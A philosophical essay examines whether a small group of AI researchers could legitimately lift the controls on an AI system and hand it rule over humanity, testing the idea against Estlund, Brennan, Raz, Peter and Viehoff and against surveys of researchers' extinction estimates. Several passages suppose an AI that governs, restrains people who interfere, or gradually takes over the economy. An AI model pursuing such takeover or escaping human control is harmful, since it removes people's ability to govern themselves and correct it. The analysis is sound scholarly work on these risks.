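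The engineer would be unreasonable to deny that the researchers know more than she does about how the system works, but this does little to support their claim to decide. Estlund made a similar concession in 2003, when he granted that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely, other things being equal. He argued that one could still reasonably doubt that the educated part of a population would govern the rest more wisely, because education may go along with some distorting trait that cancels its benefits. In the same way, the engineer can accept that studying AI improves a person's judgement of AI and still doubt that the people who have studied it most are the best judges of whether it should rule.

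Agreement about values would not remove the difficulty. Suppose everyone agreed on a standard for a worthy successor, such as being conscious and kind. Some people would still be better than others at telling whether a given system met the standard, and qualified people could still disagree about who the better judges were. Estlund makes this point about political standards in general, arguing that even if all qualified people accept the standards, they need not accept anyone's claim to be an expert on them.

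Widening the gap in knowledge does not help much either. Aristotle replied to Plato that many people deliberating together may do better than the wisest few. But he conceded, as Estlund notes, that someone wise enough to gain nothing from consulting the others ought to rule them. A superintelligent system might meet that condition. Estlund's own argument has no such exception, because it depends on what qualified people can doubt, and they can doubt a machine's wisdom at least as easily as a person's. His argument would stop applying only if the evidence of superiority became so plain that denying it would be crazy.

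The expert veto, the most promising of the milder schemes, also relies on ranking people by what they know. A panel that may block a majority because it knows more would need some further justification, such as the voters having set it up themselves.

Estlund treats rankings more severely than majority rule, though both put some people under the power of others. His reason is that someone who loses one vote may win the next, while someone who has fewer votes than her neighbour is formally and permanently subject to him. A handover would put everyone outside the lab under this kind of permanent power, and the researchers too as soon as they lost control of the system.

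The researchers could try to argue without the comparison. If they presented evidence that any qualified person could follow, they would no longer be asking people to submit to their judgement, and they would have at least the start of a justification. But they would then be advising the public, and would have to wait for its answer.

### Insufficient, or the wrong kind of ground

Denying that experts are bosses leaves open whether expertise contributes anything to authority. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, separates three positions:

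- Expertise is sufficient for legitimate political authority. This is the epistocrat's claim, and the one that the charge of fallacy denies.
- Expertise is necessary but not sufficient, so that an authority needs it together with something else.
- Expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient, because it is the wrong kind of ground and authority comes from another source.

She uses these positions to sort out a dispute between Joseph Raz and Stephen Darwall about authority. Raz thought that an authority exists to serve the people under it. People already have reasons to act, such as a reason to get off a burning plane, and an authority is legitimate if they would comply with those reasons better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Its directives then replace their own weighing of the reasons. Peter argues that such an authority must know what reasons people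 have, or defer to someone who does. A flight attendant who shouts random instructions in a panic has no legitimate authority, even if the instructions happen to empty the plane.

Raz's theory seems to give experts authority, and Darwall attacked it with an example about retirement. A financial expert knows how you should save for old age, and you would do best to follow her instructions, perhaps even to treat them as orders. Darwall holds that she still has no authority over you. You may be foolish to ignore her, but you are not accountable to her for your savings. In his view, authority requires the standing to hold people accountable, which a democratically elected government can have. That standing comes from relations in which people answer to one another, not from expertise.

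Raz accepted that the adviser has no authority. He replied that expertise is relevant to authority "only when it is mixed with other considerations", such as a need for coordination. He and Darwall therefore agree that expertise is not sufficient for authority, but Raz thinks it can be part of the basis and Darwall thinks it is the wrong kind of basis altogether. If Raz is right, the researchers have part of what they need and can look for the rest, whereas if Darwall is right, another ten years of testing would bring them no closer to having authority.

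Peter doesn't entirely agree with either of them. She thinks that expertise can ground authority if an expert's directive triggers a reason that people already have. Without a rule about which side of the road to use, drivers have a reason to coordinate but no way to do it. Once an authority tells them to keep left, they have a duty to do so. The retirement adviser's instructions trigger no such reason, and it seems the researchers' order to obey the system wouldn't either. Drivers all want to avoid collisions and hardly care which side they drive on, whereas people disagree about whether there should be a succession at all. An expert's directive might bind people later, if a community had already chosen a handover and needed someone to settle the timing.

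Peter adds that expertise tends to reach its limits quickly in politics, where decisions depend on facts and values that are hard to establish. When others validly contest the experts' claims, expertise cannot support authority, and people have to rely on procedures for which they hold one another accountable. Few decisions, if any, fit this description more clearly than succession. But her view also creates some difficulty for the researchers' opponents, because she thinks that ignoring available expertise can make a decision illegitimate. If there were sound and uncontested findings about how the system behaves, a public that voted without regard to them would be open to this criticism.

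### If nobody gives an order

The arguments of Raz, Darwall and Peter all concern directives, but the researchers plan to lift the controls without giving anyone an order. The researchers might say they need only permission to act, and people do many things that affect others without first finding a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.

Researchers who give up the claim to authority and ask only for permission gain less than they may hope. In the full statement of his view, Estlund applies the acceptability requirement to legitimacy, which is a matter of permission, and only a weaker counterpart to authority. He thinks interfering with people's bodies or property is harder to justify than putting them under an obligation. He therefore allows authority, but not coercion, to rest on consent that a person would have been wrong to refuse.

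The researchers have a better reply, which is that Estlund limits the question of legitimacy, for convenience, to violence, incarceration and threats of either, because states ultimately use these to enforce the law. Entering a password is not violent and locks nobody up. Whether the requirement applies to the researchers may therefore depend on what their system goes on to do.

If the system kills people, its makers are parties to violence on the largest possible scale. If it governs, it will eventually restrain people who try to interfere with it. The only justification offered is that twelve people judged the system fit to rule, and the engineer can reasonably doubt that judgment. In these cases the requirement applies almost as Estlund states it, with the addition that people who knowingly set up an enforcer share responsibility for the enforcement.

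But the system might never threaten anyone. It might outbid people for land and electricity, run every business better than its human competitors, and own nearly everything within a few decades. People would live on whatever it chose to give them, or would gradually stop having children. The researchers' opponents can apply the requirement to this outcome only if they also assume that placing people under the lasting control of something they can neither refuse nor remove is an exercise of power over them, and needs the same kind of justification as coercion.

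The premise is plausible because imposing an outcome restricts a person's choices, which is also what makes coercion objectionable. A threat of prison makes it much harder for her to choose as she otherwise would, but she can still disobey. An imposed outcome, like the flooding of the valley, gives her no order to disobey. It would be strange if the researchers needed a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view to lock the engineer up for a night, but not to decide how she and everyone else would live from then on.

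The premise risks covering too much. Printing changed the lives of millions of people whom nobody had asked, and a new supermarket can close every shop in a village. Nobody thinks Gutenberg needed a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. The premise does not apply to these cases because the people affected kept the means to respond. Governments could regulate printers, and villagers can shop elsewhere or campaign for different planning laws. A handover would remove those means. For the same reason, the premise does not imply that an AI laboratory acts wrongly whenever it does something without asking the public. If a company builds a powerful system and keeps it under controls that a legislature can tighten, it has not yet placed anyone under a power they cannot remove.

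The researchers might also argue that they own the system and that owners may do as they like with their property. But property is a set of rules that courts and police enforce, so it needs an acceptable justification too. It is hard to see why every qualified point of view would accept a rule of ownership that included the right to end other people's self-government.

Ball's gradual scenario remains a problem even with the further premise. Nobody in it decides on succession, so there may be no act for the requirement to forbid. Someone who wants to prevent that form of succession needs an argument about what governments should do, which a principle that only limits the use of power does not provide.

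### How firmly Estlund holds the requirement

Estlund has never claimed to prove the acceptability requirement. In 2003 he wrote that people could reasonably deny the pope's superior wisdom, but he called this a premise and offered no argument for it. In the book he mostly answers objections. When the philosophers David Copp and Gerald Gaus complained that he had given the requirement little positive support, Estlund agreed.

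Estlund instead defended his method, which he calls the provisional leap. If a theory would benefit from some step, and there is no strong reason to think the step is false, a theorist may assume it, see what the resulting theory looks like, and investigate the step more closely if the results are promising. Darwin, he points out, had no good evidence for any particular mechanism of inheritance, and his theory was still worth pursuing. But a theorist may not make what Estlund calls the flying leap, which is to conclude that the step is true because it would make for a great theory.

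The requirement also applies to itself. It can help to justify or condemn a use of power only if no qualified point of view rejects it, and Copp, who seems reasonable enough, rejects it. Estlund answers that to count as qualified, a person must have the right view about who is owed an acceptable justification. He gives reasons for this but admits that they are hardly conclusive. Estlund's theory therefore discounts in advance the objection of a successionist who rejects the requirement, and the successionist may fairly suspect that it does so too easily.

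This argument against the researchers going ahead therefore depends on the premise that power over others needs a justification every qualified point of view could accept. The researchers can deny that premise, but they would then need a principle that lets them act on their superior knowledge without also letting a true church rule unbelievers or a witness jail an acquitted man. They could appeal to how much is at stake in succession, but a church that believed it was saving people from eternal punishment could say that even more was at stake.

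The researchers' opponents can show that expertise alone does not confer authority without relying on the acceptability requirement. Raz reached that conclusion from a theory in which authority serves people's existing reasons, and Brennan reached it with the example of a dietitian. It shows that something is missing from the researchers' case, but not that they could never find it. To show that no ranking of people by wisdom could supply what is missing, their opponents need the acceptability requirement, and therefore Estlund's leap. Brennan's own defence of epistocracy, which starts from the incompetence of some deciders, is compatible with the weaker conclusion but not with this stronger one.

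## The argument that incompetent deciders should be excluded

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Jason Brennan argues for epistocracy without the premise that Estlund rejects. He relies instead on what he calls the anti-authority tenet. If some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, he argues, that is a reason not to give them authority over others. The epistocrat then has to show only that some people should not have power, not that experts deserve it. Brennan also puts Estlund's question to voters. Each of them holds a small share of power over him, and he asks who made them his boss.

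The dozen researchers could use the tenet against the public. They would say that their knowledge doesn't entitle them to rule, but that people who understand neither the system nor the stakes should not decide the matter for everyone.

### Three juries

Brennan starts with three imaginary juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway. The second follows some of the evidence but convicts because of wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third is made up of Christians who convict a man for being a Muslim. In each case, the jurors later admit how they decided, or other strong evidence reveals it. Brennan thinks that none of the defendants has a duty to accept the verdict, and that a government would act unjustly if it knowingly enforced such a verdict.

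He generalises from the juries to the competence principle. In the 2011 version, it is unjust to use force or threats to deprive people of life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects in life significantly, if the decision came from an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. It is also unjust if that particular decision was made in an incompetent and morally unreasonable way. Under this principle, it would be unjust to enforce a jury's one careless verdict even if the jury decided nearly all its cases well.

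Munn's *Against Democracy Epistocracy* quotes the later wording of the principle from Brennan's book *Against Democracy* (2016). In this version, such decisions are only "presumed to be unjust", bad faith replaces moral unreasonableness, and the principle covers decisions that harm people's prospects rather than all those that alter them. Brennan adds that political decisions are presumed legitimate and authoritative only if competent bodies make them competently and in good faith. The change from "alter" to "harm" helps successionists argue that the principle doesn't cover a handover, since they expect one to improve everyone's prospects. They would still have to deny that losing self-government is a loss of liberty.

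The principle concerns how people decide, so a correct answer does not excuse a bad method. Brennan imagines a physician who asks a witchdoctor what to prescribe. The witchdoctor tosses alphabet soup into burning fat, and the letters happen to spell the name of a drug. Even if it is the right drug, the physician has wronged the patient by exposing him to a serious risk. So even if succession is good, the researchers would still have to show that they reached that conclusion competently.

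Brennan extends the principle from juries to governments because governments also make momentous decisions and force people to live with them. Police officers, judges and ministers therefore owe the public competence, and so do the voters who choose its rulers. If a majority votes at random, or out of racism, it wrongs everyone else who must live under the result. A decision on succession would have higher stakes than any election, and nobody could opt out of it. (The researchers might deny that entering a password is force, but that reply fails here too if imposing a permanent outcome needs the same justification as coercion.)

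### Whether one bad vote wrongs anyone

A single voter rarely changes the result of an election, so it is hard to see how an ignorant vote could violate anyone's rights. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Objection* (Umbers 2019) distinguishes two readings of Brennan's argument and rejects both. *Response to Umbers* (Lai 2019) explains Umbers's argument about risk. With two options, only 200,001 voters and a slight lean towards one side, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 12.3 million. Even a malicious vote therefore puts other people at less risk than driving a car, which people are allowed to do.

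Lai thinks this defence creates a problem for democrats who also believe in a duty to vote. If a vote makes so little difference that casting it badly is harmless, then not voting is harmless too. Democrats could instead argue that non-voters free-ride on members of their group who vote to protect its interests. But a member who votes ignorantly may cancel out another member's informed vote, which is worse for the group than not voting.

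Brennan instead answers that holding a vote is a form of power even when that vote changes nothing. A verdict loses its authority if we learn that many jurors were rabid racists, and no juror can excuse himself by saying that his vote made little difference.

Whoever is right about elections, the researchers could not defend their role by arguing that each of them adds only negligible risk. One person's bad judgement almost never decides a vote among billions, but it easily could in a group of twelve, and a researcher who used the passwords alone would certainly decide the outcome.

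### The lesser injustice

Brennan suggests enforcing the principle with a voter exam, similar to a driving test, that covers basic social science and the candidates. He grants for the sake of argument that any such exam would violate the acceptability requirement, because qualified people will disagree about where competence begins. His example is Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except which ones her clever and reasonable sister supports. She may be a competent voter, but she would fail the exam. He also grants that people could reasonably worry about hidden biases among those who pass.

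Restricted suffrage and universal suffrage are therefore both unjust in practice, the one because it breaks the acceptability requirement and the other because it breaks the competence principle. To find out which is worse, Brennan compares each of them with something familiar:

1. Voting-age laws are unjust, since some seventeen-year-olds would vote better than many adults. Enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent is also unjust, and it is worse.
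2. Restricting the vote to people who can demonstrate competence would be about as unjust as voting-age laws.
3. Universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.
4. Therefore universal suffrage is more unjust than restricted suffrage.

This comparison concerns only how the two systems treat people. Brennan also expects restricted suffrage to produce better policies, but he is less sure, because a party in power could use the exam to disqualify its opponents. He suggests trying restricted suffrage first in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

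Munn disputes the third step. Existing democracies already exclude people for incompetence, including children and, in Australia, anyone whose unsoundness of mind prevents them from understanding what voting is. So these democracies seem to belong with the voting-age laws in Brennan's comparison. Brennan can reply that the current standard is far too low, but then he needs to say what the right standard is. Munn complains that Brennan relies on platitudes about competence instead.

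Munn also argues that an exam would repeat the injustice it was meant to cure, since people who failed it would lose control over their own lives. This argument seems less convincing, because Brennan objects to careless deciders, and people governed by competent ones don't have that complaint. They can still ask why they should obey a government they had no part in choosing, but that is Estlund's objection, which Brennan has already granted.

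Even if Brennan is right about elections, his comparison does little to support the researchers, because it depends on the exclusion being mild. A seventeen-year-old gets the vote next year, and someone who fails the exam can study and take it again, but a person left out of the decision on succession may never get another chance. An exam would also admit many people, whereas the researchers would exclude everybody except themselves. And New Hampshire could drop its exam after ten years if it worked badly, but humanity could not reverse a permanent loss of control.

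### Letting citizens define competence

Brennan granted Estlund's objection in 2011 only for the sake of argument, and he has since tried to answer it. He argues that epistocracy is compatible with public reason liberalism, the family of theories that accept something like Estlund's requirement. In his view, people can disagree about what political expertise is and who has it, as long as they accept the general principle that those in power should be competent and use a fair procedure to settle what that principle means. Gerald Gaus, a public reason liberal, defends democracy in a similar way, as a fair and reliable means of choosing between rival interpretations of principles that everyone accepts.

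One procedure Brennan describes is modelled on the elections of the Venetian republic. It begins with five hundred citizens drawn by lot. Further lotteries alternate with votes that require large majorities, producing a council of twenty-one people who write the legal definition of competence. Brennan trusts ordinary citizens with the definition but not with the vote because he thinks voters tend to have sound standards and apply them badly. For example, they want prosperity but misjudge which candidate would bring it.

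Estlund could object that some people would accept the procedure and still reject the ranking of citizens it produced. But he already accepts that a vote can bind the losers to a law they reject, so he needs to explain why a law about competence is different. His best explanation is probably his complaint about permanent subjection, which has less force against an exam that anyone can retake than against a handover.

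Brennan's later argument is worse for the researchers than his earlier one. A council drawn from the public might well decide that people must not judge whether an AI system they created is fit to rule. In any case, the researchers have not gone through any such procedure and have only their own opinion that they are competent.

### What the evidence says about voters

Brennan relies on several studies of voters, mostly American. In one, Caplan found that the public is systematically wrong about which economic policies would serve its aims. Scott Althaus estimated statistically what Americans would want if they were fully informed about politics but otherwise the same, and found that it differs systematically from what they actually want. Andrew Healy found that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. Brennan concludes that if Caplan and Althaus are right, voters do worse than chance at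 choosing leaders and policies.

The findings, as he reports them, don't support such a strong conclusion. Even if informed people would choose differently, a coin wouldn't necessarily choose better than uninformed people do. Munn adds that economic rationality is only one standard, since a competent voter might accept some economic cost to advance social justice or protect the climate.

Others doubt that epistocracy would be better. *Against Epistocracy*, a reply to Brennan's 2016 book, argues that he has not shown that experts would make less damaging errors than voters, since politically knowledgeable people are often dogmatic and social scientists disagree with one another. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, thinks Brennan's case against majorities is strong but suspects that we don't know enough to make epistocracy work well.

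All this evidence is about ordinary politics, and someone who misjudges the effects of a tariff may still judge well whether AI should succeed humanity. The closest evidence on lay people and AI comes from deliberative polls. In these polls, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, studies briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again.

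Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report a poll about chatbots that Meta and Stanford University held over a weekend in October 2023. It had 1,545 participants in four countries, and a control group of 1,108 people completed the surveys without taking part in the discussions. The share of participants who thought that AI has a positive impact rose in every country:

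| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Growing agreement with a true statement about AI is better evidence that people's judgment has improved than growing optimism about AI. Chatbots do reproduce biases in the data they learn from, and agreement that they do rose by more than eleven points in Spain and the United States, though by only 3.9 in Germany and 2.9 in Brazil. The views of people who already used chatbots and people who did not also converged. But only about 9 per cent of those first surveyed took part, and they may have been unusually willing to learn.

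In November 2025, a similar forum asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. These lay people drew a sensible distinction, and a handover would remove the safeguard they wanted.

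Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another poll, about a Colorado law on automated decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. None of these polls was about succession. At most, they suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI policy sensibly after some preparation.

### Whom the principle excludes

The competence principle could exclude the public, the experts or both, depending partly on what competence means. Brennan's juries are incompetent because they ignore the evidence, think wishfully, or act on unreasonable moral attitudes. If competence means avoiding these faults, the researchers, who have spent two years testing and arguing, are competent. Most of the public would not meet this standard today because they have not thought about the question. But nobody has asked them to, and many might meet it after a year of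 hearings.

The witchdoctor may be sincere and study the soup for hours, but his method is still unreliable, so care is not enough for competence. If competence requires a reliable method, nobody has shown that they are competent to decide on succession. We trust surgeons because we know what happened to earlier patients, but no group of people has ever handed the future to another kind of being and learned whether that was a good choice. The opening case stipulates that the researchers judge this better than anyone else, but they may still not be competent, just as the person with the steadiest hands in a village without doctors is not thereby competent to perform heart surgery.

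*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that the more is at stake in a vote, the more competence voters need. If the same holds for other deciders, a decision on succession requires more competence than any other because the most is at stake, whoever makes it. AI researchers could not meet that standard just by knowing more than the public does.

The argument also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Brennan's jurors admit their incompetence or there is strong evidence of it, and nobody has comparable evidence against the researchers. If people count as competent until proven otherwise, the lack of a track record excludes neither the researchers nor the public. But Brennan would give the vote only to people who can demonstrate their competence, and under that rule the lack of a track record excludes everyone. The stricter rule seems right for a decision that nobody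 can reverse. Similarly, a patient may turn down a surgeon who has never operated, and doesn't have to prove that the surgeon would do it badly.

Munn would set the standard much lower. Existing democracies usually require voters to understand the nature and significance of voting and to be able to choose between options. He thinks this could satisfy the acceptability requirement, and he points out that a risk is undue only above some threshold. Nearly every adult could meet a similar standard for succession, perhaps by understanding that humans might lose control for good, and the public would then be competent to decide. But voters can correct a bad choice at the next election, so a standard that is high enough for elections may be too low for a choice they could never correct.

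Preparation could raise the standard without excluding many people. In *Citizens' Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Michele Giavazzi argues that because voters decide jointly, they owe one another well-founded beliefs. He suggests requiring periodic training instead of a test. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends a lottery for the right to vote, which he expects to produce a more competent electorate than universal suffrage. Either scheme might produce voters who had thought carefully about succession, but neither could give them experience of deciding it.

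Excluding people can also make the remaining group less competent. According to *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, people should take part in deliberations about their own interests even if they are not the best judges of those interests. Twelve researchers could learn a good deal about what people would lose under a system's rule by consulting those people, but they have not done so.

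### Exclusion does not appoint anyone

Even if the principle did exclude the public, and the researchers passed every test of competence, it would not follow that the researchers may decide. When a court throws out a verdict because the jurors were asleep, it may order a new trial or release the defendant, but it doesn't hand the case to the best-informed person in the public gallery.

Brennan agrees. When Caplan praised his argument on the website Econlib (2011), a reader asked how taking the vote away from ignorant people could avoid the expert/boss fallacy. Brennan replied that the anti-authority tenet does not by itself establish that anyone should have power, and so does not justify rule by experts. Another reader objected that deciding who is competent is itself a power, which raises the question of authority again. A third pointed out that non-voters would end up under the power of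 those who could still vote.

These readers have a point about elections. Somebody has to govern, so taking the vote away from some people gives those who keep it more power over those who lose it. Brennan can accept this because he is comparing two systems that both put someone in charge, and he thinks his is less unjust.

A decision to hand over control is different, because nobody has to make it. If nobody is competent to decide, people can go on governing themselves as well or as badly as they do now. The researchers could reach their conclusion by elimination only if they added that someone must decide soon and that nobody else is fit to. The competence principle supports neither claim. Like the acceptability requirement, it has little bearing on Ball's gradual scenario.

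The principle does help in the earlier case, where the public is about to vote for a charming system that will let people starve. Voters who ignore the evidence resemble Brennan's irrational jury, and the minority has a right not to have the decision enforced against them. The researchers could refuse to lift the controls, since refusing to carry out an unjust decision does not require authority over the people who made it. They would need to show that the voters had ignored the evidence rather than weighed it differently. Even then, they would gain no right to lift the controls the following year for a system they liked better.

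## Whether outsiders could recognise an expert on succession

Even if people outside the lab were willing to obey whoever judges succession best, they would still have to find out who that is. Daniel Viehoff bases an argument against epistocracy on this difficulty in *Authority and Expertise* (2016). He grants that some people judge political questions better than others, and he does not rely on Estlund's acceptability requirement. His argument should therefore interest anyone who shares Estlund's conclusion about the researchers but doubts that Estlund's argument establishes it.

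### Obedience as a remedy for poor judgment

Viehoff asks how one person's knowledge could give another person a duty to obey. He prefers an answer close to Raz's, that obeying someone who judges our duties more reliably than we do helps us do what we already ought to do. He sees no reason why respect for experts should take the form of obedience, when we could listen to them carefully or give them trophies.

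In one of his examples, someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself but can tell you how to do it. You have a duty to try to save the patient, and because you don't know medicine, the best way to do so is to obey the doctor. He therefore has authority, and you ought to do what he says because he says it.

Now suppose that three passengers claim to be doctors and shout contradictory instructions, and you can't tell which to believe. Even if one of them is a doctor, that no longer helps you. Viehoff concludes that an expert has authority over you only if you can identify her, and what she directs you to do, more reliably than you could judge the matter yourself. He calls this the identifiability condition. It concerns what people are able to do, so someone who could recognise the expert but doesn't bother still has a duty to obey. The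 engineer at the power company could not escape such a duty by refusing to read the researchers' evidence. But in the case described, she could not check their reasoning even if she tried.

Political authority also has to meet what Viehoff calls the convergence condition. A government claims to bind nearly everyone in its territory, and tasks such as settling who owns what require most people to follow the same decisions, so most people would have to be able to recognise the same expert. If the engineer's most reliable guide on succession is a philosopher in Oslo and her brother's is the head of a rival laboratory, each guide might have authority over one sibling, but neither could have authority over both.

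### How good the choice of expert has to be

Let e be the probability that the true expert is right about succession, f the probability that a false expert is right, and r the probability that the engineer is right if she relies on herself. If she picks the true expert with probability p, then obeying whomever she picks makes her right with probability pe + (1 − p)f. As long as the true expert is better than the false one, obeying beats relying on herself only if

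p > (r − f) / (e − f)

Say the true expert is right nine times in ten and the engineer six times in ten, so that e = 0.9 and r = 0.6. The threshold then depends on how bad the false expert is:

| Probability that the false expert is right (f) | Engineer must pick the true expert with probability above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |

Viehoff claims that the engineer must be more reliable at identifying the expert than at judging the matter, and usually quite a bit more. As a comparison between two probabilities, this is too strong. It is true if false experts are always wrong, because she judges succession correctly only six times in ten and would have to choose the right expert more than two-thirds of the time to gain by obeying. But if false experts are right more than 15 per cent of the time, she can gain by obeying even if she picks experts less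 reliably than she judges succession, and someone who merely guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time.

His underlying reason still holds, because a policy of obeying has to leave her better off, and it may not. If f = 0.4 and she picks at random between two candidates she can't tell apart, she would be right 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than on her own. With ten candidates and only one true expert, she would be right 45 per cent of the time.

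The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas Viehoff counts how far an expert goes wrong as well as how often. Suppose that wrongly handing over control is ten times as bad as wrongly refusing to, because people can reconsider a refusal. Suppose too that the engineer and the true expert err only by refusing, while the false expert, an enthusiast, errs only by handing over control. If a wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.4 from the engineer's own judgment, 0.1 from the true expert's, and 6 from the false expert's (with f = 0.4). The engineer should then obey only if her probability of picking the true expert is above about 0.95.

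If wrongful refusals were the serious mistakes, she would do better to obey either candidate than to trust her own judgment. So an opponent and a supporter of succession may disagree about how sure she has to be, even if they agree about how often everyone is right.

### Judging shoes and judging morals

Viehoff thinks people could not agree on who the political expert is, mainly because the expert would need to be good at moral judgment. The doctor on the plane has authority only if you ought to save the patient. Governments claim more than this, because they tell people what to do all things considered, which means weighing moral considerations against each other. An order to accept succession would also require this weighing, because it would have to settle whether humanity should give way as well as how a handover would work.

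People often identify experts by their record. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell who makes good ones, because judging whether a shoe fits takes different skills from making it. Two people with opposite views about medicine can agree that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's. But Viehoff argues that to judge whether someone's past moral decisions were right, you have to use your own considered view of the same moral questions, since you have nothing else to measure them against.

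The dozen researchers have a record of predictions and a record of value judgments. An outsider could check any predictions they made about how earlier systems would behave against what happened. But if they also judged that an earlier system deserved more freedom than a court or a school had given it, she could assess that judgment only by her own view of what such a system deserves. An engineer who values human self-government will find wisdom in people who took its loss seriously, while a listener persuaded by Faggella may find that the same people cared too much about one species.

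People can still learn from a better moral judge. Viehoff allows that people often have to act before they have thought a matter through. If you often disagree with a friend at first but agree with her after more reflection, you have good evidence that she judges better than you do under pressure. But people who reach different considered views will end up agreeing with different friends. A shared morality might still let them rule out some candidates, since nearly everyone would reject a judge who defended slavery, but it wouldn't help them choose among the many left.

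Outsiders could look at how someone reasons instead of what she has concluded. Viehoff thinks this involves a trade-off. A lack of bias is fairly easy to see, because people also display it outside moral questions, but too many people have it to single anyone out. A special sensitivity to moral considerations would single someone out, but outsiders would again need moral judgment to recognise it.

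In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) describes the same obstacle for a government trying to select competent voters. He doesn't require ordinary people to recognise these voters, since expert officials could design an exam. But the officials could not ask whether eating meat is wrong, because moral experts disagree about the answer. They could test how well people reason about moral questions, which he accepts as a reasonable sign of moral knowledge, but not whether people want to act on that knowledge, because those who don't would lie. In an exam on succession, officials could similarly ask what follows if only conscious beings matter, but they could not mark down a candidate for thinking that humanity should stay in charge.

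### Obeying experts without knowing that they are experts

A small child benefits from obeying its parents without knowing that their better judgment justifies their authority. Viehoff considers whether a society could likewise benefit from obeying an authority without knowing what justifies it. If everyone obeyed whoever headed a national AI institute out of habit or loyalty, and those heads happened to be the best judges of succession, people would accept the same authority without having to agree on what makes someone wise.

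He doubts that such an arrangement would keep working. Power would also attract people without expertise to the job of heading the institute. As they succeeded, holding the office would become a weaker sign of good judgment, and people who had never known why they should obey it would have no reason to notice. Nobody would be well placed to correct them, since the office-holder would gain from their mistake. Kogelmann gives a similar argument about moral motivation. If volunteering were a sign of good character and the state gave volunteers the vote, people who only wanted the vote would start volunteering, and volunteering would become a less reliable sign.

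An epistocrat could reply that succession is a single decision, so the researchers would need authority only long enough to make it. The sign by which the public recognised them as experts might not have time to become unreliable. But the public would also have no time to find out whether that sign had ever been reliable, and after a handover nobody could replace the AI system in charge.

### What Viehoff's argument leaves open

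Viehoff says much less about what the researchers were discussing, which was lifting the controls without giving anyone an order. His argument concerns the duty to obey, and he expressly sets aside the question of when states may use force. If he is right, the engineer has no duty to cooperate with the twelve. But opponents of the twelve still need a principle about imposing outcomes on other people to conclude that the twelve may not enter the passwords.

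He also admits that his argument rests on facts about pluralistic societies. If people's considered moral views came to agree, or if it became clear from every point of view that one judge was superior, the argument would no longer hold.

Experts can still hold office even if most people cannot recognise them. Some offices have authority for reasons unrelated to the holder's expertise, such as the need to coordinate. Whoever appoints someone to such an office can choose the most reliable candidate, even if most people could not identify her, because they obey the office anyway. A legislature could appoint the dozen researchers to a commission on succession, provided that it had the authority to decide the matter. Viehoff warns that people who write rules meant to last decades or centuries should be modest about selecting experts, because later problems may call for other virtues. Appointing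 a commission whose choice was permanent would call for at least as much caution.

### When experts' claims are contested

Peter is more favourable to expertise. She thinks it can sometimes ground authority because people can be accountable to the truth, including truths about what they have reason to do. Someone who believes something false despite readily available evidence is open to blame, much as they would be for acting wrongly.

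But it can't do so where others validly contest the experts' claims, as Peter expects them to on matters such as abortion, climate change and social services. Expertise can't be necessary for authority either, because governments would then lose all authority whenever the experts didn't know the answer. Two people who disagree without knowing which of them is right can still appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result, and Peter thinks that a political community can do the same.

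Peter's argument and Viehoff's can lead to different conclusions. If the researchers had sound evidence that most people couldn't follow, Viehoff would deny them authority because people couldn't identify them as experts, while Peter would ask whether anyone could validly contest their claims. The existence of objectors isn't enough to undermine expertise, since doctors don't stop being experts on smoking when a tobacco company pays people to doubt its dangers. Peter doesn't give a complete test for when a challenge is valid. Disagreement among people who have studied the evidence is a better sign of a valid challenge than disagreement between them and the public, so it matters how far experts on AI disagree.

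### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest in a series of surveys, begun in 2016, of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In December 2024 the respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives their median answer as 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean as 18.3 per cent. The spread matters more here than the median. The commentator Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile was 1 per cent and the 75th was 25 per cent, with some answers as high as 100.

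Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to join an earlier round because he thought many of its questions took the danger for granted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four differently worded questions produced similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent on three of them and 10 per cent on the other. That addresses the worry about wording better than the possibility that sceptics stay away. Neither problem gives much reason to think that the experts actually agree with one another.

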